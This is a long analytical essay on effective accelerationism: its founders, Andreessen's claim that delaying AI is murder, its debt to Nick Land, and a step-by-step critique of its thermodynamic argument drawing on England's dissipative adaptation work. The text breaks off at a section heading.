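# Effective accelerationism and the claim that slowing AI is a form of murder

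## What effective accelerationism is and what would make its position non-negotiable

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology and markets to advance as fast as possible, artificial intelligence above all. They expect growth to solve problems such as poverty and to spread intelligent life beyond Earth, and they oppose most attempts to slow it. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry that advanced AI could kill everyone.

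In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, an essay in much the same spirit as effective accelerationism. In it he called deaths "a form of murder" if they would have been prevented by an AI that was kept from existing. People do not usually bargain over murder, so if Andreessen and those who agree with him mean the word literally, a regulator who proposes a six-month pause has nothing to offer them. If they mean something weaker, a compromise may be possible.

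### From late-night talk to a movement

The people who started e/acc met in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, during the Covid pandemic. Many were engineers at large technology companies who used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work, as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024). Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when the accounts Based Beff Jezos, zestular (who also wrote as "swarthy") and creatine_cycle took credit for a new philosophy. Swarthy's newsletter of 31 May already defended the idea against readers who took it for effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism.

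On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous user, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They trace life, intelligence and markets to a single physical tendency of matter to arrange itself in ways that capture and use energy. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence, as does the British philosopher Nick Land. They argue that regulators cannot steer such a complex system, and that trying to do so suppresses the variety that lets it adapt.

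The early Spaces drew fewer than ten listeners. By December 2023 they drew up to 10,000, several times a week, according to The Free Press. In an early 2023 Space, Bayeslord attributed the movement's growth to two things, according to an attendee's rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that many people already held the beliefs but lacked a name for them, and that the founders kept their principles short and vague, which gave critics little to attack. Kevin Roose's *The Automation Race*, in the New York Times, described a November 2023 party where hundreds of people filled a San Francisco nightclub under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die".

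In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon (Fortune, 2023), a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The account had about 67,100 followers by then, according to Studio Dirt. Verdon had also founded Extropic, a startup with about $14 million in seed funding that designs a new kind of chip for running AI models. In Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he said he wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to come quickly and to stay outside the control of any one company or government. The most visible advocate of faster AI therefore also had a business that stood to gain from it. He may still be sincere, but his opposition to regulation is weak evidence of principle.

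### The quarrel with effective altruism

The founders of e/acc began by mocking effective altruists, who try to work out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. "We decided to troll them a bit", Jezos said in the 2023 Space, and he credited the movement's name to a friend called Zesty. In a post that Mother Jones quotes, he dismissed charity as a waste and recommended investing in startups.

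A fear of centralised power lay behind the mockery. Bayeslord traced part of it to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and paraphrased it as recommending global surveillance and world government to keep dangerous technology in check. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruist causes, was gaining political influence at the time, and bayeslord began to think such a regime might arrive quickly. Jezos worried about talented friends who had grown depressed about the future after reading too much about AI catastrophe, and he wanted a culture that would make builders feel like heroes.

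The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. E/acc supporters called people who wanted such measures "decels", short for decelerationists. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, told a defence forum that the government could not embrace "effective acceleration" with AI because it was too dangerous.

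The founders Jezos and bayeslord both said repeatedly that they supported alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling it "valuable work". *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the main disagreement is over whether markets align AI by themselves. That seems right. If competition makes AI safe, a pause adds no safety to set against the deaths that occur during it. Someone who doubts that competition will make AI safe sees a pause as a precaution, but still has to ask what harm the delay would do.

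### Founders, followers and fellow travellers

It helps to separate the people who wrote e/acc's founding texts, the people who adopted the label, and the people who share some of its conclusions or phrases without joining the movement. Journalists often write as though everyone who favours fast AI belonged to e/acc. The Free Press, for instance, reported one unnamed source's claim that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to quit during the company's 2023 leadership crisis had an e/acc mindset. Wanting to keep their chief executive is poor evidence that they shared the philosophy.

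Verdon, bayeslord, swarthy and creatine_cycle are founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). Its followers are more varied and include Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion. Tan tweeted that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes the tweet with some amusement, because the essay's author belongs to an older and more radical accelerationist circle. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, the writer adopts the label after looking for reasons not to, but describes himself as "more moderate in practice". Putting e/acc on a profile therefore shows that someone sympathizes with the movement, but not that they accept its thermodynamics or think regulators are killers.

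Andreessen is a follower of the movement. In the 2023 Space he said he was not sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He then said that society had stagnated for fifty years and should push progress as hard as it could, and asked whether that was e/acc. Jezos replied, "Nailed it". By the end of the year Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his profile and had listed Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. He also has large holdings in AI companies, and he can speak as an investor without using the movement's vocabulary. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, named bad government policy as the top threat to startups and appealed to American technological supremacy.

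David Sacks and Jensen Huang share conclusions with effective accelerationists but are not part of the movement. Sacks is the venture capitalist whom President Trump chose in late 2024 to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. Both have argued in public against letting fear of catastrophe drive policy. But Roose, the Free Press and The New Atlantis all named prominent supporters when the movement was at its most fashionable, and neither man is among them. Their absence from three articles is weak evidence that they are not members, but their views on regulation are even weaker evidence that they are. Similarly, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked to Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me" but does not call himself e/acc.

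This last group matters more now than it did in 2023. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes the movement as mostly dead because its view of AI became normal, and a commenter there adds that a philosophy naturally fades once it has won. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, is far more hostile but similarly observes that the belief that building powerful AI quickly is a moral imperative has left the fringe. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that in September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War declared that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". The post shows that its writer had adopted the movement's opposition to effective altruism, but it is not evidence that they had adopted its ethics.

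### What "slowing AI" can mean

The measures that people call slowing AI differ in how much delay they cause and in whom they put in charge.

- A pause stops the training of more capable frontier models for a time. (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence.)
- Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities grow, without stopping them.
- Licensing requires a developer to get permission from an authority before training or releasing certain models.
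- Liability makes a developer pay for harm afterwards, and requires no permission.
- Testing before release holds a finished model back while someone examines it. The examiner may or may not have the power to block it.
- Disclosure rules oblige developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

Someone can consistently reject one of these and accept another. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing as a way to go faster, because slower development goes more smoothly and therefore gets further sooner. An accelerationist persuaded by that argument could support pacing and still reject a pause.

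The murder argument applies more strongly to some of these measures than to others, because it is about deaths caused by delay. A one-year pause could mean losing whatever lives AI would have saved in that year. A duty to publish a safety plan might take staff a few weeks to meet, and may not delay AI at all. Someone concerned only about deaths from delay should therefore oppose a pause most strongly and have little objection to disclosure.

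The measures rank differently under the founders' other argument, which is about centralised control. A licensing office that approved every application within a day would cause almost no deaths by their reckoning, but it would still give officials the power over AI that Verdon wants nobody to have. Opposition to licensing is therefore weak evidence of whether someone believes the murder claim. Opposition to a pause is stronger evidence, and opposition to every measure, however little time it takes, suggests a reason other than lost lives.

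### Three readings of the murder claim

A sacred value, which psychologists also call a "protected value", is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Keeping a family house is a sacred value for someone who would refuse any sum for it, but not for someone who would sell it for ten million dollars. Psychologists have found in experiments that such refusals are often less firm than they sound.

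Whether supporters of e/acc would have to refuse a pause also depends on which value they would hold sacred. If it is human life, they would have to believe that the risk of catastrophe is negligible or that a pause would not reduce it, because a pause that reduced the risk would save lives too. They would need neither belief if acceleration itself were sacred.

The founding texts lean towards acceleration. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* aims for the growth of civilisation and intelligence, professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and accuses no one of murder. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, by the technology critic Molly White, presents Andreessen's claim about murder as an expression of e/acc's core belief, and the philosophy as cover for wealthy people's interests. She may be right about those interests, but the murder charge she attributes to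 the movement came from Andreessen, its most famous follower, more than a year after the founders set out their principles.

People can interpret the charge that slowing AI is murder in three ways. The first is as an absolute prohibition, under which nobody may delay life-saving AI for any benefit, just as nobody may kill an innocent person for any benefit. The second is as a claim that delay kills people, with "murder" conveying how many die and how seriously to take their deaths, though a large enough danger could still outweigh them. The third is as rhetoric meant to rally supporters, or to make opponents ashamed and afraid to speak.

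The 2023 Space offers some support for the second and third. Andreessen talked about the "opportunity cost" of slow progress, an economist's term for what one gives up by choosing one thing over another, which implies weighing the options. Jezos granted that more variety brings more potential for both harm and benefit, and thought the tradeoff worthwhile. He also called e/acc "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning a message designed to spread. These remarks don't settle what Andreessen meant in a manifesto months later, and the transcript is too rough to rely on heavily for exact wording.

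Designing a message to spread also doesn't show that its author disbelieves it, since people can exaggerate sincerely. A doctor who tells a smoker "you are killing yourself" chooses the words for their effect and believes the danger is real. Someone could similarly believe that delaying AI causes millions of deaths, call it murder because that is the strongest word available, and withdraw the word when questioned while keeping the belief. The second and third readings can therefore both be true of one person, and people's actions are a better guide than how fierce they sound.

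| | Absolute prohibition | Heavy cost | Language to rally or intimidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they bargain? | No, whatever the offer | Yes, if the delay buys enough safety | Yes, while the public language stays fierce |
| Do they judge allies and opponents by one standard? | Yes; an ally who delays AI is as guilty | Yes, in proportion to the delay | No; they accuse only opponents |
| Do they bear costs for the principle? | Yes, even heavy ones | Up to a point | Few or none |
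| What do they say when pressed? | They repeat the prohibition and resent the question | They name a risk that would justify delay | They soften the claim or change the subject |

No single row is enough to establish whether someone's position is non-negotiable. Someone who believes slowing AI is always wrong may still accept a mild law to prevent a harsher one if they expect to lose a vote, much as a pacifist may vote for the smaller of two military budgets. Someone who considers delay a serious harm, but one that can be weighed against others, may refuse every offer in public to get better terms. The answer may also differ between a founder, a follower who displays the movement's label, and an official who has borrowed one of its phrases.

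The row about costs needs particular care with investors. An investor who opposes a licence that would burden companies he owns has given up nothing for his principle, however passionately he states it. Cases in which supporting speed conflicts with his self-interest are more informative, such as when a government he supports holds back a new model, or when a rule would slow his competitors more than his own firms.

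## Nick Land's accelerationism and what e/acc took from it

The founders of e/acc took much of their picture of capitalism from the English philosopher Nick Land, who started from *Anti-Oedipus*, a 1972 French book by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They asked what a revolutionary should do about the world market. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from it. Deleuze and Guattari suggested going further in, and borrowed a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". They thought that markets dissolve old customs and hierarchies, and had perhaps not yet dissolved enough. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) pairs this passage with an 1848 speech in which Marx favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution.

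In the 1990s Land taught at the University of Warwick. He presented "Meltdown", his best-known text, at a Warwick conference in 1994, and he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the university in 1995. According to Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, the group saw digital technology as a way to revive the revolution that had failed in Paris in May 1968. Land left academia in 1998 after a breakdown, resurfaced in Shanghai, and by the early 2010s was a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy. Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, coined the term in 2008.

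### How the loop works

A thermostat turns the heating down when a room gets too warm and up when it gets too cold, so the temperature stays near where it started. Engineers call this negative feedback. In positive feedback, each change produces more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

Land thinks trade and industry form a positive feedback loop that drives the modern world. Profits from trade pay for better machines, better machines make goods cheaper and increase trade, and the new profits pay for still better machines, without anyone having to intend it. The philosopher Vincent Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, explains that firms can't easily opt out because one that spends its profits on its owners' pleasures loses ground to a rival that spends them on equipment. People first built machines to get other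 things they wanted, but competition rewards those who build machines in order to build more machines, so building them becomes an end in itself.

Land named this reversal in "Teleoplexy", a 2014 essay whose title joins the Greek word for purpose to "complexity". In it he writes, "Acceleration is techonomic time". "Techonomic" fuses technology and economics, which Land regards as one process with one history. *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital*, from non.copyriot, quotes the line and interprets it as describing a capitalist system that models itself and changes its own rules as it runs.

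In this scheme, politics is the thermostat, because taxes, tariffs, welfare programmes and safety rules all pull the loop back towards a state people find tolerable. In *Meltdown*, Land calls the institutions that do this the "Human Security System". By the 2010s he mostly blamed "the Cathedral", the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin's term for the universities, media and bureaucracies that Yarvin thinks really govern the West.

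Land expects the thermostat to fail because it is too slow. Deliberation takes time, and upheavals come closer together as the loop speeds up, so by the time the public starts to debate a change, it is too late to act. *Meltdown* lists thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before it. If the halving continued, the gaps would add up to 512 years and the thresholds would converge on 2012, but no singularity occurred that year.

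Land calls capital a form of intelligence because markets solve problems that nobody in them understands as a whole. Firms try different techniques, and prices and profits show which ones work. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had described markets similarly, as an order that no one designed. Land goes further and expects the process to build artificial minds that can do the work people now do for it. Until then, in his view, humanity is capital's "temporary host, not its master". Even rich investors don't control the system, since they gain from it only by doing what maximises profit. Land thinks human habits and needs will get in the way once machines can replace people, and in 1994 he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

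Land deserves some credit as a forecaster. The physicist Steve Hsu recalls on his podcast, *Manifold*, that many computer scientists in the 1990s avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of ridicule. Land told Hsu that even then he had been completely sure the world would turn out this way. He also favoured neural networks, which learn from data, over their main rival at the time, systems of hand-written rules. But in 1995 he told the Guardian that a big upheaval was coming the following year, and after Donald Trump's return to office he admitted to Compact that this was not the near future he had foreseen. His success with AI is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show that nobody can stop it.

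Some critics also doubt that capital could ever do without people, since prices still depend on what human buyers want. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article, finds Nick Land's account of capitalism's tendencies persuasive but his philosophy contradictory, and questions the break between capital and human subjectivity that he celebrates.

### One premise, several politics

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek shared Land's enthusiasm for technological change but drew socialist conclusions from it. In their 2013 "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", they urged the left to use advanced technology to get beyond capitalism. Land dismissed the project because he considered technology and capitalism inseparable. He argued that anything that reliably speeds up society will be capital "necessarily, or by essence".

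Land wins this argument by definition. If a socialist state's laboratories advanced faster than any private company's, he would have to call the state's programme capital. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect socialist planning to fail.

Land cares little about his allies' reasons. He told Lê about communists who want to push markets forward until machines have made human labour obsolete. He disputes their theory but says "I'm your brother" because they recommend acceleration. Some neo-Nazis also use the word "accelerationism", to mean using terrorism to cause social collapse. People who agree that capitalism is self-reinforcing can want outcomes as different as socialism, a race war or a stock market boom.

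In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) argues that left and right accelerationists both make the mistake of treating technology as a mythic force rather than something people make and could control. The question of who controls it then tends to disappear. He counts e/acc as a corporate version of right accelerationism that offers the "pseudo-solution of merging with technology". His criticism bears on arguments about slowing AI because, if the pace of AI depends on decisions by particular companies, investors and governments, different decisions could change it.

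### What the founders of e/acc kept and changed

In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders credit Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They call the limit civilisation is heading towards the "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the first sentence of Land's "Meltdown". They share his doubt that officials can steer the economy, but they replaced his French philosophy with thermodynamics and dropped his taste for upheaval. Xenogothic finds e/acc embarrassing because it lacks the revolutionary feeling that accelerationism had been a name for.

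The founders are less fatalistic than Land. In a 2025 conversation with the Russian philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, Land compared history to providence and said it was close to heresy to think that God's plan could go off course. The *Notes* claim only that physics makes futures with larger and smarter civilisations more probable, and that a society under rigid control should lose to a more adaptable one "on sufficiently long timescales". The founders also say that too much regulation slows progress.

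E/acc's founders are closer to Land on the fate of humans than many of their followers may realise. Matt Southey, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Land, told Hsu that e/acc differs from Land because it promises acceleration "for the benefit of humans". That accurately describes what many people in Silicon Valley hope for, but the founders say that consciousness must leave biological bodies to spread to the stars, and some of them call themselves post-humanists. Unlike Land in "Meltdown", they do promise that something people value will survive, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones.

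This difference affects the charge that delay is murder, which assumes that the deaths of individual people are a grave wrong. Land's theory has no such premise. He describes forces that restrain capitalism as obstacles. When he told Lê that he had a negative view of China's talent for containing capitalism, he added that he meant this "technically, not negative morally". Andreessen names Land among the patron saints of his manifesto, but his concern for lost lives must have come from another source.

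The founders of e/acc are openly optimistic. Land rejects both "optimistic" and "pessimistic" as emotional categories that don't apply. "The acceleration isn't progress", he says in Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025); he calls it entropy with speed attached. Yet he isn't worried, and Southey says this is because Land thinks smarter minds have better values.

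Most AI safety researchers start from the opposite assumption, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. A brilliant machine might want only to make paperclips. Land replies that anyone who wants an end must also want the means to it, such as greater intelligence, and concludes that there are no final goals, only instrumental ones. This doesn't follow, because a person who exercises to be healthy would stop if exercise made her ill, which shows that health was her goal. Southey knows of almost nobody else who holds Land's view.

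Even if Land were right, the values of a superior mind might look terrible to the people it replaced. *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker report, describes a party for Land in San Francisco at which the musician Grimes told him she felt an urge to "make it stop and see beauty more". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful.

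Both Land and the founders of e/acc want people to help the process along, which is odd if it needs no help. In "Meltdown" Land calls for sabotage and describes all political institutions as targets. In the early 2010s he preferred "exit", meaning escape to places beyond the reach of progressive government. By 2025 he was recommending only cooperation: "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." The founders ask people to build technology and defend the freedom to build it. The "unconditional accelerationists", whom Land praised in 2017, attached no political programme to the process, which is more consistent with the view that the outcome is settled.

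In the recent profiles by Compact, The Spectator and The New Yorker, Land does not judge e/acc by name. When Compact asked about his influence on the technology industry, he said he had "no idea" how large it was and was not in regular contact with anyone there. In early 2026 he spent a week meeting technologists in San Francisco and was delighted. "Everyone seems to be doing amazing things", he said. If he judges e/acc by what its members recommend, as he judges the communists, he should count those members as allies and ignore their hopes for humanity.

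### Whether anyone can be guilty of delaying the inevitable

Andreessen's accusation is about deaths that happen because someone kept an AI from existing. If the process that produces AI is unstoppable, in the strict sense that nobody can even postpone it, then a regulator who tries to stop it may be foolish but causes no such deaths.

If AI's arrival is strictly inevitable, a regulator who tries to slow it causes no deaths, because the AI arrives on the same day whatever he does. This problem is separate from whether he has free will. Land likes to compare his view to Calvinism, and Calvinists blamed sinners for sins they believed God had ordained. A murderer in such a world could be blamed in the same way, because he still causes a death.

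The accusation has little basis even if it is changed to attempted murder, because people who ask for a pause usually mean to save lives. The law in many places would punish a man who fires into an empty bed because he thinks his enemy is asleep in it. His case also has no victim, but he means to kill.

Accelerationists have a better reply, which is that people can delay history's final outcome but not change it, and that the delay can lead to deaths. Suppose an economy has to grow a thousandfold before it can produce some life-saving machine. That takes about 72 years at 10 per cent annual growth and about 142 at 5 per cent. The machine arrives in both cases, but with slower growth people go without it for another seventy years, and those it would have saved in that time die.

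Lê suggested to Land that capitalism is a track nobody can leave, and that politics decides only how fast we travel along it. Land replied that Lê had it "exactly right". The founders of e/acc need to assume something similar, because their complaint that over-regulation slows progress makes no sense if nothing can slow it.

The reply makes blame possible again, but it gives up strict inevitability and the argument that resistance is therefore futile. An accelerationist can't consistently claim both that a pause would achieve nothing and that it would kill people by delaying AI. And if a pause can delay AI by a year, researchers can use that year to look for ways to make it safer. Whether they would find any can't be settled by appealing to inevitability.

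Land's own account of Chinese history also suggests that governments can do much more than change the speed of the process. He told Lê that the Chinese were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and that it took a century of humiliation by foreign powers before capitalism escaped their control. The communists shut it down again until Deng Xiaoping's reforms, and Land thinks the present government may still be looking for a way to contain it. If a state can hold the process back for generations, people alive today can learn very little about their own future from the claim that it is inevitable.

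Land argues that containment usually fails because rulers don't cooperate. In Renaissance Italy, a military engineer whom one city turned away could offer his invention to its rival, so no city could safely refuse an advantage that its enemies might accept. Hsu offers nuclear power as a modern example of how one country can slow a technology within its borders while another carries on. He thinks fear kept Americans from building reactors on the scale they should have, while China now has more under construction than the rest of the world combined.

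But this makes acceleration depend on rivalry between governments, a political condition that could change. Land accepts this when he says a China with global dominance and no competitors would probably put capitalism back under control. Bayeslord's fear of a world government makes sense only if such a government could restrain technology. Someone certain that nothing could stop acceleration would have no reason to start a movement against the people trying to stop it.

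## The thermodynamic argument, step by step

The founders of e/acc looked to physics for a reason to expect acceleration. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts with a theory of how life began and later recommends leaving new technology to the free market. The argument relies on two thermodynamic terms. Free energy is energy that can do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy measures how widely energy has spread among particles, and it rises when free energy turns into waste heat.

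The Notes are a loose list of points, but they amount to roughly this argument:

1. When an outside source drives energy through matter, the matter rearranges itself to extract that energy and to preserve and copy its own structure. Life began this way. The physicist Jeremy England calls the process dissipative adaptation.
2. Physics "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.
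3. Evolution is a special case of this, because more copies of an organism use up more free energy.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. It finds patterns that help an organism get resources.
5. States, companies and other groups are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence too, as Land had said.
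6. Competition among varied experiments adapts faster than central control, which relies on models that are too simple and suppresses variety.
7. The universe is therefore biased towards larger and smarter civilisations. The founders call this bias the "will of the universe".
8. People should follow that will by speeding the process up, and governments should not over-regulate technology.

England's work is relevant to steps 1 to 3. Steps 4 and 5 are the founders' extension of it. Step 6 comes from biology and economics, so it could be right even if the physics is wrong.

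### What the Crooks theorem compares

Friction slows a billiard ball by turning its motion into heat in the cloth. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth happen to push together and set the ball rolling, but nobody will ever see it. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks showed how the odds of such a reversal depend on the heat that the original process releases. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, uses this version of the result:

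P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

P(forward) is the probability that particles follow a particular path from a given starting point. P(reverse) is the probability that they retrace the path from its end. Q is the heat that goes into the surroundings on the forward path, and T is their temperature, which the theorem assumes is constant. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy, so kT is roughly the energy of one particle's random jostling. The number e is about 2.718.

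A process that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 20 kT is nearly 500 million times as likely. The founders probably got the word "exponentially" from this formula.

But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, while step 2 compares two possible futures. A burning house releases a great deal of heat, so the ashes will not turn back into a house, but we can't infer from this whether a house will catch fire.

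### The least heat a bacterium can release

England wanted to know what the theorem implies for things that copy themselves. Suppose each one makes copies at a rate g, and a new copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate δ. Over any short interval, the ratio of copying to un-copying is then g/δ. A bacterium can divide along a vast number of microscopic paths, and averaging over them turns Crooks's equation into an inequality:

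Q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q is the average heat released in making one copy, Δs is the change in entropy inside the system (in units of k), and ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 1,000 times δ, the left side must be at least 6.9.

According to the formula, if two replicators are otherwise identical, the one that releases more heat can potentially grow faster. But a replicator can also raise its potential growth rate by being less durable. England's example is a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to break down. He estimated that each copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and experiments suggest that it releases about 10. For DNA, which takes around 30 million years to break down, the minimum would be 16. That is more than the reaction releases, so DNA couldn't copy itself this way at the same speed. RNA's lower durability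 may therefore have given it an advantage early in the history of life.

His larger example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. To find the least heat that division can release, he needed the probability of the reverse, in which one of two bacteria turns back into the food and oxygen it came from. Nobody has ever observed this, so he substituted an event he took to be more likely, in which water breaks every bond holding the bacterium's proteins together. A bacterium has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts around 600 years.

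He also had to deal with the other bacterium, which is growing and can't simply stop. The least improbable story he could find was that it divides early and one of its daughters disintegrates too, so he counted the collapse twice. His estimate of the minimum heat, in units of kT for each bond, is

2 × (20/1 + 1) = 42

where 20 is the division time in minutes and 1 is roughly the time, also in minutes, that makes a complete collapse least improbable. For the whole cell this comes to about 67 billion kT. The entropy cost of assembling the new cell adds at most 10 per bond. The heat that bacteria actually release is 220 per bond, less than six times the minimum of 42.

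England called it remarkable that the bacterium could turn chemical energy into a copy of itself so efficiently. In his own example, then, a well-adapted bacterium releases little more heat than it has to.

The bound sets the minimum heat a replicator must release to grow at a given rate, but releasing more heat won't necessarily make it grow faster. England made a similar point when he wrote that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same heat. Slow chemical reactions probably limit its growth much more tightly.

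The mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived the inequality again from different assumptions. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015) judged that it rested on "serious physical ideas" but that the biological discussion deserved further scrutiny. Kolchinsky (2024) examined that discussion in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. He shows that if copies could readily fall back into their ingredients without help, the ingredients would also have to assemble themselves without help at least as fast as existing copies could assemble them, so the thing would no longer be a replicator in any useful sense.

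Real organisms avoid this problem because they die by breaking down into waste, which isn't the reverse of copying. The heat released in copying therefore puts no general limit on the death rate. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. With that figure used for decay, the formula requires each division to generate at least 7.6 units of entropy, while England estimates the actual amount at 330 billion. A cell releases more than 7.6 kT by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel.

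Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality relating heat to reversal, but rejects the usual interpretation that it is a law about how fast living things grow and die. The founders need an even stronger claim than that law.

### Why releasing more heat doesn't make a future more likely

The Notes link to a later paper that does compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a system that starts in one condition and could end up in either of two others, B or C. They find that the logarithm of the odds of B against C depends on the difference between the two outcomes in

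ln Ω + ln R + Ψ − Φ

Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disorderly outcomes have an advantage. R is the probability of returning to the start by reversing a likely route. It favours outcomes that are easy to return from, because those are usually easy to reach, like a neighbouring valley across a low pass. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by kT. Φ measures how much that heat varies between paths.

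Step 2 keeps only Ψ. Suppose that the first two terms are equal, that the system always releases 10 units of heat on the way to B, and that the heat it releases on the way to C follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. For a bell curve, Φ is half the square of the standard deviation, or 12.5. C therefore scores 20 − 12.5 = 7.5, while B scores 10, which makes B about twelve times as likely even though the system releases half as much heat on average to get there. Perunov and colleagues say explicitly that they do not predict that systems will simply maximise the average heat released.

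The heat in the formula is also released while the outcome forms, and the outcome may release very little afterwards. In a 2015 paper, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England warned that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A wine glass that vibrates with a singer's note absorbs more and more energy until it shatters, and the shards absorb hardly any. England concluded that dissipation does not have to keep rising over time.

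Nobody can work out the first two terms for a whole economy. Perunov and colleagues admit that finding the reversal probabilities exactly would require knowing the rate of every possible transition, and anyone who knew those rates might as well run a detailed simulation. Nobody can therefore use the formula to determine whether a world with fast AI is more probable than a world with slow AI.

England himself encouraged some of the excitement. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* (2014), he said that if light falls on a random clump of atoms for long enough, "it should not be so surprising that you get a plant". He also said that one might call Darwinian evolution a special case of a more general phenomenon, which is close to step 3. According to the article, physicists generally accepted his mathematics, but his claim to have found the force behind life remained unproven.

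The first tests were computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) describes one by England and Jordan Horowitz, in which 25 chemicals reacted in an environment where only special mixtures could tap the available energy. Many runs settled into ordinary equilibrium. But the networks reached states of very strong driving, in the 99th percentile of all possible outcomes, four times as often as chance would predict. In another simulation, by England, Tal Kachman and Jeremy Owen, particles formed and broke bonds until they resonated better with the force driving them.

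These results support a modest version of step 1, in which some driven systems come to absorb energy in unusual ways. England himself said he was not claiming that this was necessarily where life came from. His former undergraduate supervisor, the Harvard chemist Eugene Shakhnovich, called any claim about biology "pure and shameless speculations". Sara Walker, who studies the origins of life, pointed to Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has dissipated energy for at least 300 years but is not alive. She thinks a theory of life also has to explain how organisms use information. That objection applies even more strongly to step 4, which attributes intelligence to the same principle without describing a physical mechanism for it.

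Physicists are still extending the idea, including to quantum systems, as in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026). Other recent work suggests that matter needs more than a flow of energy to adapt to its environment. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026), a study of tiny self-propelled particles, notes that without control over how such systems dissipate energy, they still tend to form random, unadapted components.

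Biologists have a separate reason to doubt that evolution favours whatever uses the most energy. If two organisms eat the same amount, the one that wastes less of it as heat generates less entropy and has more energy left for reproduction. *The Significance of the Entropic Measure of Time in Natural Sciences* answers that gains in efficiency are small in practice compared with the gains from finding new resources. It also cites the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology leads people to use more energy in total. Both points may often be true, but they are observations about particular species and markets. *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* finds it reasonable to expect that species will do better both by wasting less and by consuming more. Alfred Lotka proposed early in the twentieth century that evolution increases the flow of energy through living things, but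 he was reluctant to make this an absolute principle, according to *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic of biological evolution*.

### From a warm pond to the universe

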